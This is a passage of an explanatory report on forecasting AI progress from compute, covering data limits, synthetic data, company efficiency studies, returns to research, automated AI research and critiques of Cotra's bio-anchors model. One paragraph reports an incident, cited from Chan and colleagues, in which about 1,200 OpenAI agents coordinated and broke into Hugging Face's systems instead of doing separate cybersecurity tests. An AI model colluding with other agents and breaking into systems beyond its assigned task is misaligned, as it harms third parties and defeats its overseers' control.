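If large models gain less from data cleaning, they depend more on the amount of text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after adjusting for quality and repetition. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. On past trends, developers will be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they train small models on unusually large amounts of text. The 2022 version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026. According to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*, the researchers revised that forecast partly because developers had learned to make better use of existing data.

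Tenfold uncertainty about the stock of text changes the estimated date when training would exhaust it by only about two years. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported in 2024 that the amount of data on the internet was growing by about 7 per cent a year, while the amount used for training was tripling. At that rate, training sets that started at the 15 trillion tokens DeepSeek used would reach 100 trillion in 1.7 years, 300 trillion in 2.7 and 1,000 trillion in 3.8.

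The amount of compute a developer can use before the text runs out is harder to estimate, because it depends on the number of tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but this ratio only minimises loss for a given training budget. Developers often use far more tokens per parameter to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

| Tokens per parameter | Basis | Compute of a run that uses 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
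|---|---|---|
| 20 | Usual rule | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| 210 | Loss equation with the fitted values above | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| 600 | Ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek V4 | 9 × 10^26 |

The lowest of these is less than twice the estimate for Grok 4, and the highest is more than 50 times that estimate. The rule of 20 and the fitted equation both come from the work on Chinchilla, but their results differ by a factor of ten. A forecaster who projects compute beyond 10^27 FLOP therefore has to say what data the developer will train on. A developer who has used all the public text can still buy or generate more.

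### Making data with compute

Forecasters who rely on compute can reply that developers can use compute to generate data. If a model can write its own training material, then the limit on D depends on compute, and the forecast only needs to include the compute used to generate the data.

A rough version of the cost is easy to calculate. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the model that writes the text is as large as the one that learns from it, and has to produce k tokens for each one worth keeping, then

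total FLOP = (6 + 2k) × N × D

Generating synthetic data adds a third to the compute needed for training if every token is usable. If the model writes ten tokens for each one that the developer keeps, because it thinks at length or because most attempts fail, the total is 4.3 times the compute for training alone. If it writes 100, the total is 34 times. If compute grows fourfold a year, these two overheads delay a training run by about one year and two and a half years, respectively. Such delays would slow progress but not stop it, provided that models learn as much from synthetic text as from human text.

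Forethought thinks that synthetic text often teaches less. Training only on synthetic text commonly gives worse results than training on a mix that includes human writing. The article also describes a human-quality ceiling. Companies have improved their data mainly by finding or buying the best that people can produce, but once a model is better than the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because writing a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and reinforcement learning already produces data above the human level. Data in some fields has been approaching the ceiling for a while. Forethought finds it plausible that progress in those fields has not slowed, and if so, the effect is probably small.

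Experience since 2024 gives some support to the reply that more compute can produce more data. Forethought accepts that the shortage of good internet text was a drag on progress in 2025, but the overall pace held up because developers turned to reinforcement learning. Its early successes were mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer, so more compute does produce more useful data.

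The reply is weaker for work that nobody has recorded and no program can score. To cover such work, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would give an AI system about 300 years of experience. It also expects future learning methods to need far fewer examples than today's. But people and their employers would have to supply the recordings, which no amount of compute would replace. Many companies regard their internal data as their main advantage over competitors, and AI vendors currently win these companies' business by promising never to train on it.

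## People, organisations and the production of ideas

Researchers usually find better methods through many experiments, and companies decide whom to hire and what to test. A forecaster who triples the compute multiplier every year leaves this out and treats better methods as if they depended only on time. If the number of researchers or the compute for their experiments stops growing, methods may not keep improving at the past rate. Companies also differ in how capable a model they can build with the same compute, so a single multiplier for each year may not describe any actual developer.

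### Differences between developers

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured these differences. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the training compute of each and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training FLOP) + period + company + remainder

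For a score y, corrected for guessing, the log-odds are ln(y / (1 − y)). A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a model's score from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. The period term covers methods that the whole field adopts. The company term covers whatever one developer does consistently better or worse than others, including its data, engineering and use of larger models as teachers. The remainder separates a model from others that the same company released at about the same time.

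Any of these terms can be converted into a compute multiplier:

m = 10^(term / 0.79)

The period term rose by 0.69 between the earliest models and the latest, so shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold growth a year. That is close to the threefold estimate that Whitfill criticised for assuming equally good laboratories, although Mertens and colleagues allow for differences between laboratories. But the annual rate averages over uneven growth, because the multiplier had already reached 7.8 in the period between, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and did not grow after that.

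The company multipliers, measured against small developers, range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. Models from the same company also differ in efficiency. After adjusting for company and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

The researchers used a Shapley decomposition to compare the influence of compute, period and company. They added the three factors to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much of the variation in scores each one explained. Compute explains 32 per cent of the variation across all 809 models and 45 per cent among the 122 from major developers. Depending on the sample, company effects explain between 14 and 34 per cent, and shared progress, measured by period, explains between 3 and 10 per cent. In the full sample, 47 per cent of the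 variation remains unexplained.

### Why compute explains both 32 and 88 per cent

The results look very different for record-setting models. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the highest score in the earliest period and GPT-4.5 had the highest in the latest. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 per cent of Llama's score and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise compute's share at the frontier as 80 to 90 per cent.

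Both results can be true because 32 per cent is a share of the differences among all models, while 88 per cent is a share of one model's score. Suppose that each score is the sum of a compute part and an independent part for everything else, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5. Compute then explains

1² / (1² + 1.5²) = 31 per cent

of the variation. If the best model has a compute part of 4 and another part of 0.7, compute supplies 85 per cent of its score. The best model used far more compute than the rest, while most of the others differ from one another for other reasons.

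A share of one model's score also depends on the starting point chosen for counting compute, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. Measuring the change from one model to another avoids this problem. The table gives this change for the two record-holders and for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 per cent.

| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 (log-odds) | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B (log-odds) |
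|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, with rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, company and date would predict, so compute accounts for more than the whole gain. Among the small models, Nvidia's Minitron slightly outscored Google's older Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and company-specific methods contributed about as much to that reduction as shared methods. If small developers are included, the reduction in compute is about 8,000-fold.

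The frontier result depends on uncertain compute figures. The study uses about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, roughly ten times the estimates discussed earlier. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with the equation unchanged, compute would still contribute 2.2 points of the 2.5-point gain.

A check that the researchers ran without estimates for closed models is less reassuring. The best remaining model is DeepSeek V3, for which they use 10^25.8 FLOP. This is about what the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens gives if one wrongly counts all of the model's parameters. If one counts only the parameters active for each token, compute would contribute about 0.5 points to the actual gain of 1.8 log-odds points over Llama 2, instead of the reported 1.5. The same mistake would make DeepSeek, which has the lowest multiplier of the ten major developers, look inefficient.

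Some of the company effects may also reflect compute that 6 × N × D leaves out, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so they are not fully independent. The study also excludes reasoning models, so it covers little of what developers have done since 2024. The researchers repeated the analysis on a set of difficult mathematics problems and found that compute still dominated at the frontier, with shares of 75 and 73 per cent. The efficiency gap between models from the same company rose to 186-fold.

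### A multiplier that depends on research effort

The study measures differences in efficiency but not what produces them. Economists model that directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the compute multiplier and R is research effort, the model can be written as

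growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. For A to keep growing at a steady rate, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. This gives the returns to research effort:

r = λ / β = log(yearly growth of A) / log(yearly growth of R)

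Epoch AI describes r in terms of cumulative effort. Doubling all the research ever done doubles the multiplier if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2.

The difference from a time trend can be very large. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, and that the multiplier has tripled every year because research effort tripled too. If effort then stays constant, the multiplier rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. After ten years it is 12 times its starting value, while extrapolating the time trend gives 59,000 times.

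Research effort itself includes compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. They combine the inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of spending. Staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If salaries were a third of research spending and experiment compute the rest, effort would grow by

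2.5^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3) ≈ 3.0-fold a year

If companies kept hiring at that rate but got no more chips for experiments, effort would grow only 1.4-fold a year. With r at 1, growth in the multiplier would eventually slow to the same rate. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as limit the size of training runs.

The estimate of r is no more certain than the growth rate of the multiplier. If research effort triples each year, the estimates of that growth imply:

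| Growth of the multiplier per year | Basis | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 0.37 |
| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier training runs | 0.83 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 1.0 |
| 10× | Ho's guess for all of training | 2.1 |

Epoch AI points out that some of the measured progress may have come from using known methods in larger training runs. A model that attributes it all to research effort would then overstate what researchers achieved, and this error affects the higher estimates in particular. The two estimates from Gundlach and colleagues differ for this reason.

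### Research as a use of compute

Forecasters who rely on compute have a strong reply. Once AI systems can do the research, the number of researchers also depends on compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as

research labour = human researchers + A × K / c

where K is the compute available to run AI researchers and c is now the compute that one of them needs at the baseline. Better methods raise A, so the same chips support more researchers, who then improve the methods further. If AI labour does nearly all the work and nothing else limits it, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5, and each tenfold improvement in methods makes progress 1.6 times faster. If the two exponents are swapped, each tenfold improvement makes progress slower by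 the same factor. An r of 1 is the threshold between the two.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues also cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, they expect full automation to make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more cautious, treating such acceleration as plausible but calling the evidence on returns inconclusive.

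While people still do part of the work, an r above 1 is not enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each new model has to help research for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With r at 1, a gain of one point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and if all of that came from those 16 points, the gain is

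ln(4) / 16 ≈ 9 per cent per point

The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain was probably further below the threshold. But the result depends on r. If r is 2.1, the value implied by Ho's tenfold guess, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below the engineers' figure. Cunningham and his colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

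In at least one test, adding more AI labour soon brought little further progress. The research organisation METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of a small model in the NanoGPT contest. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept improving the result, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

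### Limits from experiments and larger runs

A million AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, says many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. If tests have to be close to full size, the number of useful experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. A company with enough research compute for three frontier runs can do three full-size experiments, or 3,000 at a thousandth of the size if their results extrapolate. Better methods don't improve this ratio because they make the experiments and the frontier run more efficient by the same factor.

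Whitfill and Wu studied whether labour can replace experiment compute. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they examined how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute, and from this estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. If the elasticity is above 1, companies can largely replace one input with the other. If it is below 1, a shortage of either input holds back research, and AI labour alone can cause runaway progress only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

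When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in total FLOP, the elasticity was 2.58. When they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments, the elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data are too weak to choose between the two measures. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. According to the estimate cited above, however, OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs.

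Automated researchers might also find excellent methods that work only in larger training runs, as scale-dependent innovations do. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further adds nothing until T grows too. They also give a reason to doubt that progress would stop there. Researchers may have found methods for large runs because companies were enlarging their runs. With compute fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories do now.

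Compute may even make up for a lack of skill in finding new methods. Forethought argues that when a method's advantage grows with scale, researchers who can run large experiments need less judgement to recognise that advantage.

### Copying between laboratories

A common multiplier for the whole field makes more sense if ideas spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months with little public information. Competitors learn from a successful release that an approach works, and researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them.

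If methods improve threefold a year, a laboratory that is always seven months behind needs 1.9 times the leader's compute to match it. This factor is much smaller than the gaps between companies in the study by Mertens and colleagues. Slow copying therefore can't explain most of those gaps, unless some laboratories are years behind. Private data, teacher models and engineering skill are harder to copy than ideas.

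Copying also takes resources. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Even if they understood a competitor's method on the day of its release, a new training run might take three months. Competitors can also copy from MiniMax and Zhipu, especially if the two companies publish their models, so copying does little to close the gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying, new ideas and distillation together could make up for a tenfold disadvantage at the frontier, though it thinks distillation could narrow the disadvantage severalfold.

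### Compute that companies waste or do not use

More compute does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the fivefold gap in compute between Grok 4 and GPT-5 equals about nine months of growth. The study by Mertens and colleagues doesn't establish whether xAI has a lasting weakness. Its multiplier for xAI is 13, slightly above OpenAI's 10, but the statistical error on each is close to a factor of ten. The data also end before Grok 4.

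Decisions outside the laboratories also matter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A projection based on what companies can afford would count the chips meant for those data centres as available.

Safety concerns could also lead a company or government to leave compute idle. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Partly because of such risks, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period and to develop ways of pausing specific AI research workloads.

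The effect of a pause on a forecast depends on which activities stop. Suppose that physical compute and the multiplier each triple every year, and that a developer halts its largest training runs for six months. If chips keep arriving and research continues, the first run after the pause is back on the original trend. If research stops too, the multiplier is 1.7 times lower than it would have been, and later requirements are met about three months late. If the developer also stops adding chips, effective compute is three times lower and the delay is the full six months.

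## Turning a wide range of requirements into dates

A six-month pause is small compared with the uncertainty about how much effective compute a future AI system will need. Cotra's anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP. A natural objection is that tracking compute helps a forecaster very little if the target could be anywhere across thirteen orders of magnitude. The strength of this objection depends on how fast effective compute grows.

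### From orders of magnitude to years

Suppose that a forecaster thinks the requirement is somewhere between R_low and R_high, and that effective compute grows by a factor G each year. Today's level cancels out, and the gap between the earliest and latest dates is

spread in years = log₁₀(R_high / R_low) / log₁₀(G)

The number of years needed to cross the range is the number of orders of magnitude it spans divided by the number gained each year. Growth of 3.6-fold a year gains 0.56 of an order of magnitude, and 10.7-fold growth gains 1.03.

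| Distance to cover | 1.3× a year | 2.5× a year | 3.6× a year | 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 8 years | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| Seven (Cotra's short to long horizon) | 58 years | 17.6 years | 12.6 years | 6.8 years |
| Twelve (roughly GPT-3 to the middle of Cotra's range) | 100 years | 30.2 years | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |
| Thirteen (lifetime to evolution anchor) | 108 years | 32.7 years | 23.4 years | 12.6 years |

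The first column shows what cheaper hardware alone would provide if its price halved every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed. At that pace the objection is right, since a range of a century rules out almost nothing. In the last column, the same uncertainty about the requirement spans less than 13 years.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published, uses the same division to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to perform 20 per cent of economic tasks to being able to perform all of them. The answer is roughly the distance in effective compute divided by the average speed. Davidson's central estimate of that distance is four orders of magnitude, which would take 7.2 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year and 3.9 years if it grew 10.7-fold.

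### Crox's comparison with later data

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with the rates that Epoch AI had since measured. The figures below are from Astral Codex Ten's report of the comparison, except the forecast for physical compute, which is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
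| Compute multiplier | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The number 3.6 is both the growth that the forecasters expected in effective compute and the growth that Epoch AI found in physical compute alone.

Most of the error came from the multiplier, which Cotra had estimated mainly from progress on an easy image-recognition task. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years under the original estimates, 17.9 with only physical compute corrected, 13.0 with only the multiplier corrected, and 11.7 with both corrected. The forecasters were nearly right about spending and the price of computation, but they ignored the fact that training runs were getting longer.

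The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the estimate that methods improve threefold a year has a very wide interval and depends on scale, as described earlier. If methods had improved only 1.5-fold a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would take 16.4 years.

The forecast of 3.6-fold growth also doesn't describe all of Cotra's model. At that rate, compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude between 2020 and about 2042, ten years before her median. The 2.5-fold growth implied by her long-run assumptions gives a much closer date, 2050. Her long-run spending assumptions apply only from 2025, so the 3.6-fold figure may describe the faster growth she expected before then.

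Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Davidson's model, recalculated with Epoch AI's numbers, predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030. This leaves out that Crox also lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 methods. Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks and estimated their effective compute at roughly 10^27 FLOP. Crox then used Davidson's curve to work out how much more compute full automation would take.

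| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's overall estimate of 2030 is an average that also allows for slower scenarios. Correcting the growth rates moved the date by five or six years, and the lower requirement on its own moved it by about eight. The growth rates come from data, but the new requirement depends on a guess about what current systems can do, and Crox thought anything from 1 to 10 per cent was reasonable.

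### How few inputs decide the result

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's long report was mostly an elaboration of one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If hardware keeps getting cheaper for enough decades, even the compute required by the evolution anchor becomes affordable. As quoted by Astral Codex Ten, nostalgebraist added that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had put her effort into the wrong parts of the model.

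Alexander replies that continued hardware progress was only one of many background assumptions, and that the model was still useful for calculating a date from it. Cotra's figures partly support nostalgebraist. In her long-run trends, cheaper hardware supplies just under a third of the yearly growth. Without it, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 44 years instead of 30. Her assumptions also let the price of computation fall by as much as six orders of magnitude, half of the twelve. But she expected that fall to level off, so the forecast did not need Moore's law to continue forever.

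Alexander concedes the more general point that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. Algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist mentioned almost as an aside, turned out to be the most important of these numbers.

Marius Hobbhahn, who criticised Cotra's use of single values for the rates of progress, also changed several of her inputs and ran the model again in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022):

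| | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of algorithmic progress | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Doubling time of hardware price-performance | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's computation relative to the brain's | 10× | 0.3× | 0.1× |
| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2025 | Before 2025 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
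| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

A rough calculation can separate the effects of the changes in his best guess. With the middle of each range and Cotra's spending trend, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 32 years at her rates and 26 at his. His lower figure for the model's computation also cuts the neural-network anchors' requirement by 2.7 orders of magnitude, because a tenfold change in that figure changes the requirement 63-fold. With both changes, the wait is about 20 years, or 12 years shorter. In the actual forecasting model, the date moved 16 years earlier, perhaps because an earlier date avoids the period when Cotra's ceilings slow growth.

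Faster growth also narrowed the forecast. The gap between the 10th and 75th percentiles fell from 53 years to 27. Hobbhahn thought even the original was overconfident, so he used his judgement to widen his personal estimate to 2028, 2041 and 2058 for the same three percentiles. In a later update he moved his median for AGI to 2030 or earlier, and withdrew the only one of his changes that had made the dates later. That change measured hardware progress in 32-bit arithmetic, while developers were training models with fewer bits.

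An earlier post, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, had also objected to the single values, arguing that a corrected distribution would be much wider and that the model might then do little to reduce anyone's uncertainty. The range widens more toward later dates. Suppose effective compute gains 0.8 of an order of magnitude a year, so that twelve orders take 15 years. If the true rate is 0.4 higher, the date comes five years earlier, but if it is 0.4 lower, the date comes 15 years later.

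Epoch AI's calculator for such forecasts uses a baseline of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80 per cent interval that extends down to 0.244. If physical compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute grows by twelve orders of magnitude in 12.5 years at the baseline rate and in 15 years at the low end.

### Whether the middle of the range held up

Alexander thinks the choice of anchors mattered less than critics thought. The highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the average falls near the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He says removing all the others barely changes the model's estimates.

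Cotra put 35 per cent of the probability on anchors below the medium horizon and 35 per cent above it, including the 10 per cent she reserved for higher requirements. Because these weights balance, the median stays near the medium anchor, about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, with or without the other anchors. Hobbhahn's best guess is almost as balanced, but his aggressive version puts 57 per cent below the medium horizon, which moves the median into the range of the lower anchors.

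A stable median is weak evidence that the middle anchor is right, since two badly chosen extremes would also cancel out. It also doesn't narrow the tails, which planning for an early or late arrival depends on. Alexander concedes that the result may have been luck.

He also says that, over twelve orders of magnitude, the differences between the horizon anchors hardly matter compared with algorithmic progress, but the conversion to years doesn't support this. At 3.6-fold annual growth, the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons take 12.6 years to cover, while correcting the multiplier shortens the forecast by 8.5 years. His defence is better on the narrower point that a forecaster who kept Cotra's central requirement and corrected her growth rates would have reached about the dates that many people now expect, though nobody knows yet whether those dates are right.

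### What tracking compute can rule out

A wide range becomes narrower as developers pass its lower part. Suppose a forecaster spreads 90 per cent of the probability evenly over requirements from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, or 7.5 per cent for each order of magnitude. The other 10 per cent is for the possibility that the requirement is higher or that compute will never be enough. Now suppose that effective compute has reached 10^28 FLOP and no such AI exists. The lowest four orders are gone, and the forecaster divides what remains by 70 per cent:

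| | Effective compute at 10^28 FLOP | Three years later, at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per order of magnitude | 10.7% | 16.0% |
| Chance of meeting the requirement in the next year | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Chance that the whole range is too low | 14.3% | 21.4% |

Each year without success raises the chance of success in the following year. It also raises the chance that the forecaster chose the wrong range, but a forecaster who assigned no probability outside that range would never notice.

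Passing a given level of compute is good evidence against a requirement at that level only if somebody trained a suitable model with that much compute and there was time to see the results. Hobbhahn guesses that it could take up to four years after the compute becomes available to develop and train the model and for the economy to transform. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains 4.1 orders of magnitude in four years, so the absence of a transformed economy today would rule out only requirements more than about four orders of magnitude below the present frontier. Hobbhahn also thought Cotra had cut the probability of low requirements too much, because even a model like GPT-5 might have been transformative, though he didn't think it likely.

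Compute can also limit how late the date is likely to be, which is the use Karnofsky defended in Cold Takes. An upper bound on the compute requirement has to be lowered before it can serve as a central estimate. Epoch AI's calculator derives an upper bound from text prediction, then reduces its distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of the original. This turns 10^32 FLOP into 10^30 and 10^39 into 10^35. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the first adjustment brings the date forward by 1.9 years and the second by 3.9. The five-sevenths factor is a judgement, and the bound assumes that developers will keep using roughly the present kind of model.

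### If growth slows

Fast growth keeps the range of dates manageable even when the range of requirements is wide, so the forecast depends on how long that growth lasts. Crox expected physical compute to keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030. After that, each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train the next generation of models, and about as much again to serve customers.

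Suppose that the requirement is between two and twelve orders of magnitude above today's effective compute. Halving growth here means halving the orders gained each year, so that 10.7-fold growth becomes 3.3-fold. (Halving the factor itself would leave 5.35-fold growth, a much milder slowdown.)

| Growth of effective compute | Earliest date | Latest date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7× a year throughout | 1.9 years | 11.7 years | 9.7 years |
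| Physical compute at half speed, methods unchanged | 2.6 years | 15.9 years | 13.2 years |
| Both at half speed | 3.9 years | 23.3 years | 19.4 years |
| Both at half speed after four years | 1.9 years | 19.3 years | 17.4 years |

If growth in physical compute slows and methods keep improving at the same rate, the spread of dates grows by about a third. The spread doubles if progress in methods slows in proportion, which is plausible because researchers need compute for experiments and some methods only help in larger runs.

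The last row shows why compute is most informative shortly before a slowdown. If the requirement is equally likely to fall in each of the ten orders of magnitude, developers cover 10.3 per cent of the probability each year while growth is fast and 5.1 per cent afterwards. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should therefore assign a higher yearly chance of success to the near term than to later decades, even with no opinion about which requirement is right. If growth stopped entirely after four years, developers would have covered only 21 per cent of the range, and the remaining 79 per cent of the probability would have no date.

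### Running a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs the date depends on. The forecaster gives each input a low, a central and a high value, changes one at a time, and records how far the date moves. In this example, the central requirement is a million times today's effective compute. Physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and the multiplier threefold, so effective compute reaches the requirement in 5.8 years. The range for the multiplier comes from the estimates discussed earlier.

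| Input | Range tested | Resulting wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement, relative to today | 10^3 to 10^9 | 2.9 to 8.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Growth of the multiplier | 10× to 1.5× a year | 3.9 to 8.2 years | 4.3 years |
| Growth of physical compute | 4.5× to 2× a year | 5.3 to 7.7 years | 2.4 years |
| All three together | Most to least favourable | 1.8 to 18.9 years | 17.1 years |

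Here the requirement matters most and physical compute, the best-measured input, matters least, but this order depends on the ranges used. When forecasters compared Cotra's inputs with those of the tournament mentioned earlier, spending growth made the largest difference among the inputs they could compare.

The last row shows that changing one input at a time understates the possible delay. No single change delays the date beyond nine years, but the three unfavourable values together delay it to almost 19, because a longer distance and a slower speed compound. All three extremes are unlikely to occur at once, so a better analysis draws each input from a distribution thousands of times and reports the resulting spread of dates. The draws should also reflect correlations between inputs. If slower growth in physical compute tends to slow the multiplier too, independent draws will make late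 dates look too rare.

Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers a spreadsheet where they could change them. But her published forecast gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median, according to Astral Codex Ten. Alexander thinks that if she had used distributions for the growth rates and a formal analysis, she might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial and given early dates a higher probability.

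The evidence available in 2020 would have limited that improvement. Cotra had halving times ranging from 13 to 36 months. With physical compute growing 2.8-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude would take between 16.7 and 22.1 years at those rates. The analysis would have shown that the date was sensitive to this input, but its range would have excluded the 13.0 years implied by the threefold rate in Epoch AI's later data. To include that figure, Cotra would have had to allow for much faster progress than any of the studies she was using had found.

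## Testing whether effective compute explains anything

Forecasts based on effective compute assume that a given amount of it brings a given level of capability. Some critics object that no evidence could disprove this assumption, because forecasters infer the compute multiplier from capability. When a system performs better or worse than expected, they can change the multiplier and keep the theory. The objection is right about the definition of effective compute. But forecasters also assume that a multiplier measured on some models holds for others, and that can turn out to be false.

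### The circularity charge

Write capability as

capability = f(C × M)

where C is training compute, M is the multiplier and f is the capability curve of the baseline method. Anyone who knows a model's capability and its training compute can then solve for M:

M = f⁻¹(capability) / C

Here f⁻¹ gives the compute with which the baseline method reaches that capability. Suppose the baseline method scores 50 on some test with 10^25 FLOP and gains ten points with each tenfold increase. A new model also uses 10^25 FLOP. If it scores 60, M is 10. If it scores 53, M is 2, and if it scores 45, M is about 0.3. No score contradicts the equation, because every new model gets its own M. (A score that the baseline method could never reach leaves M undefined, which doesn't refute the equation either.)

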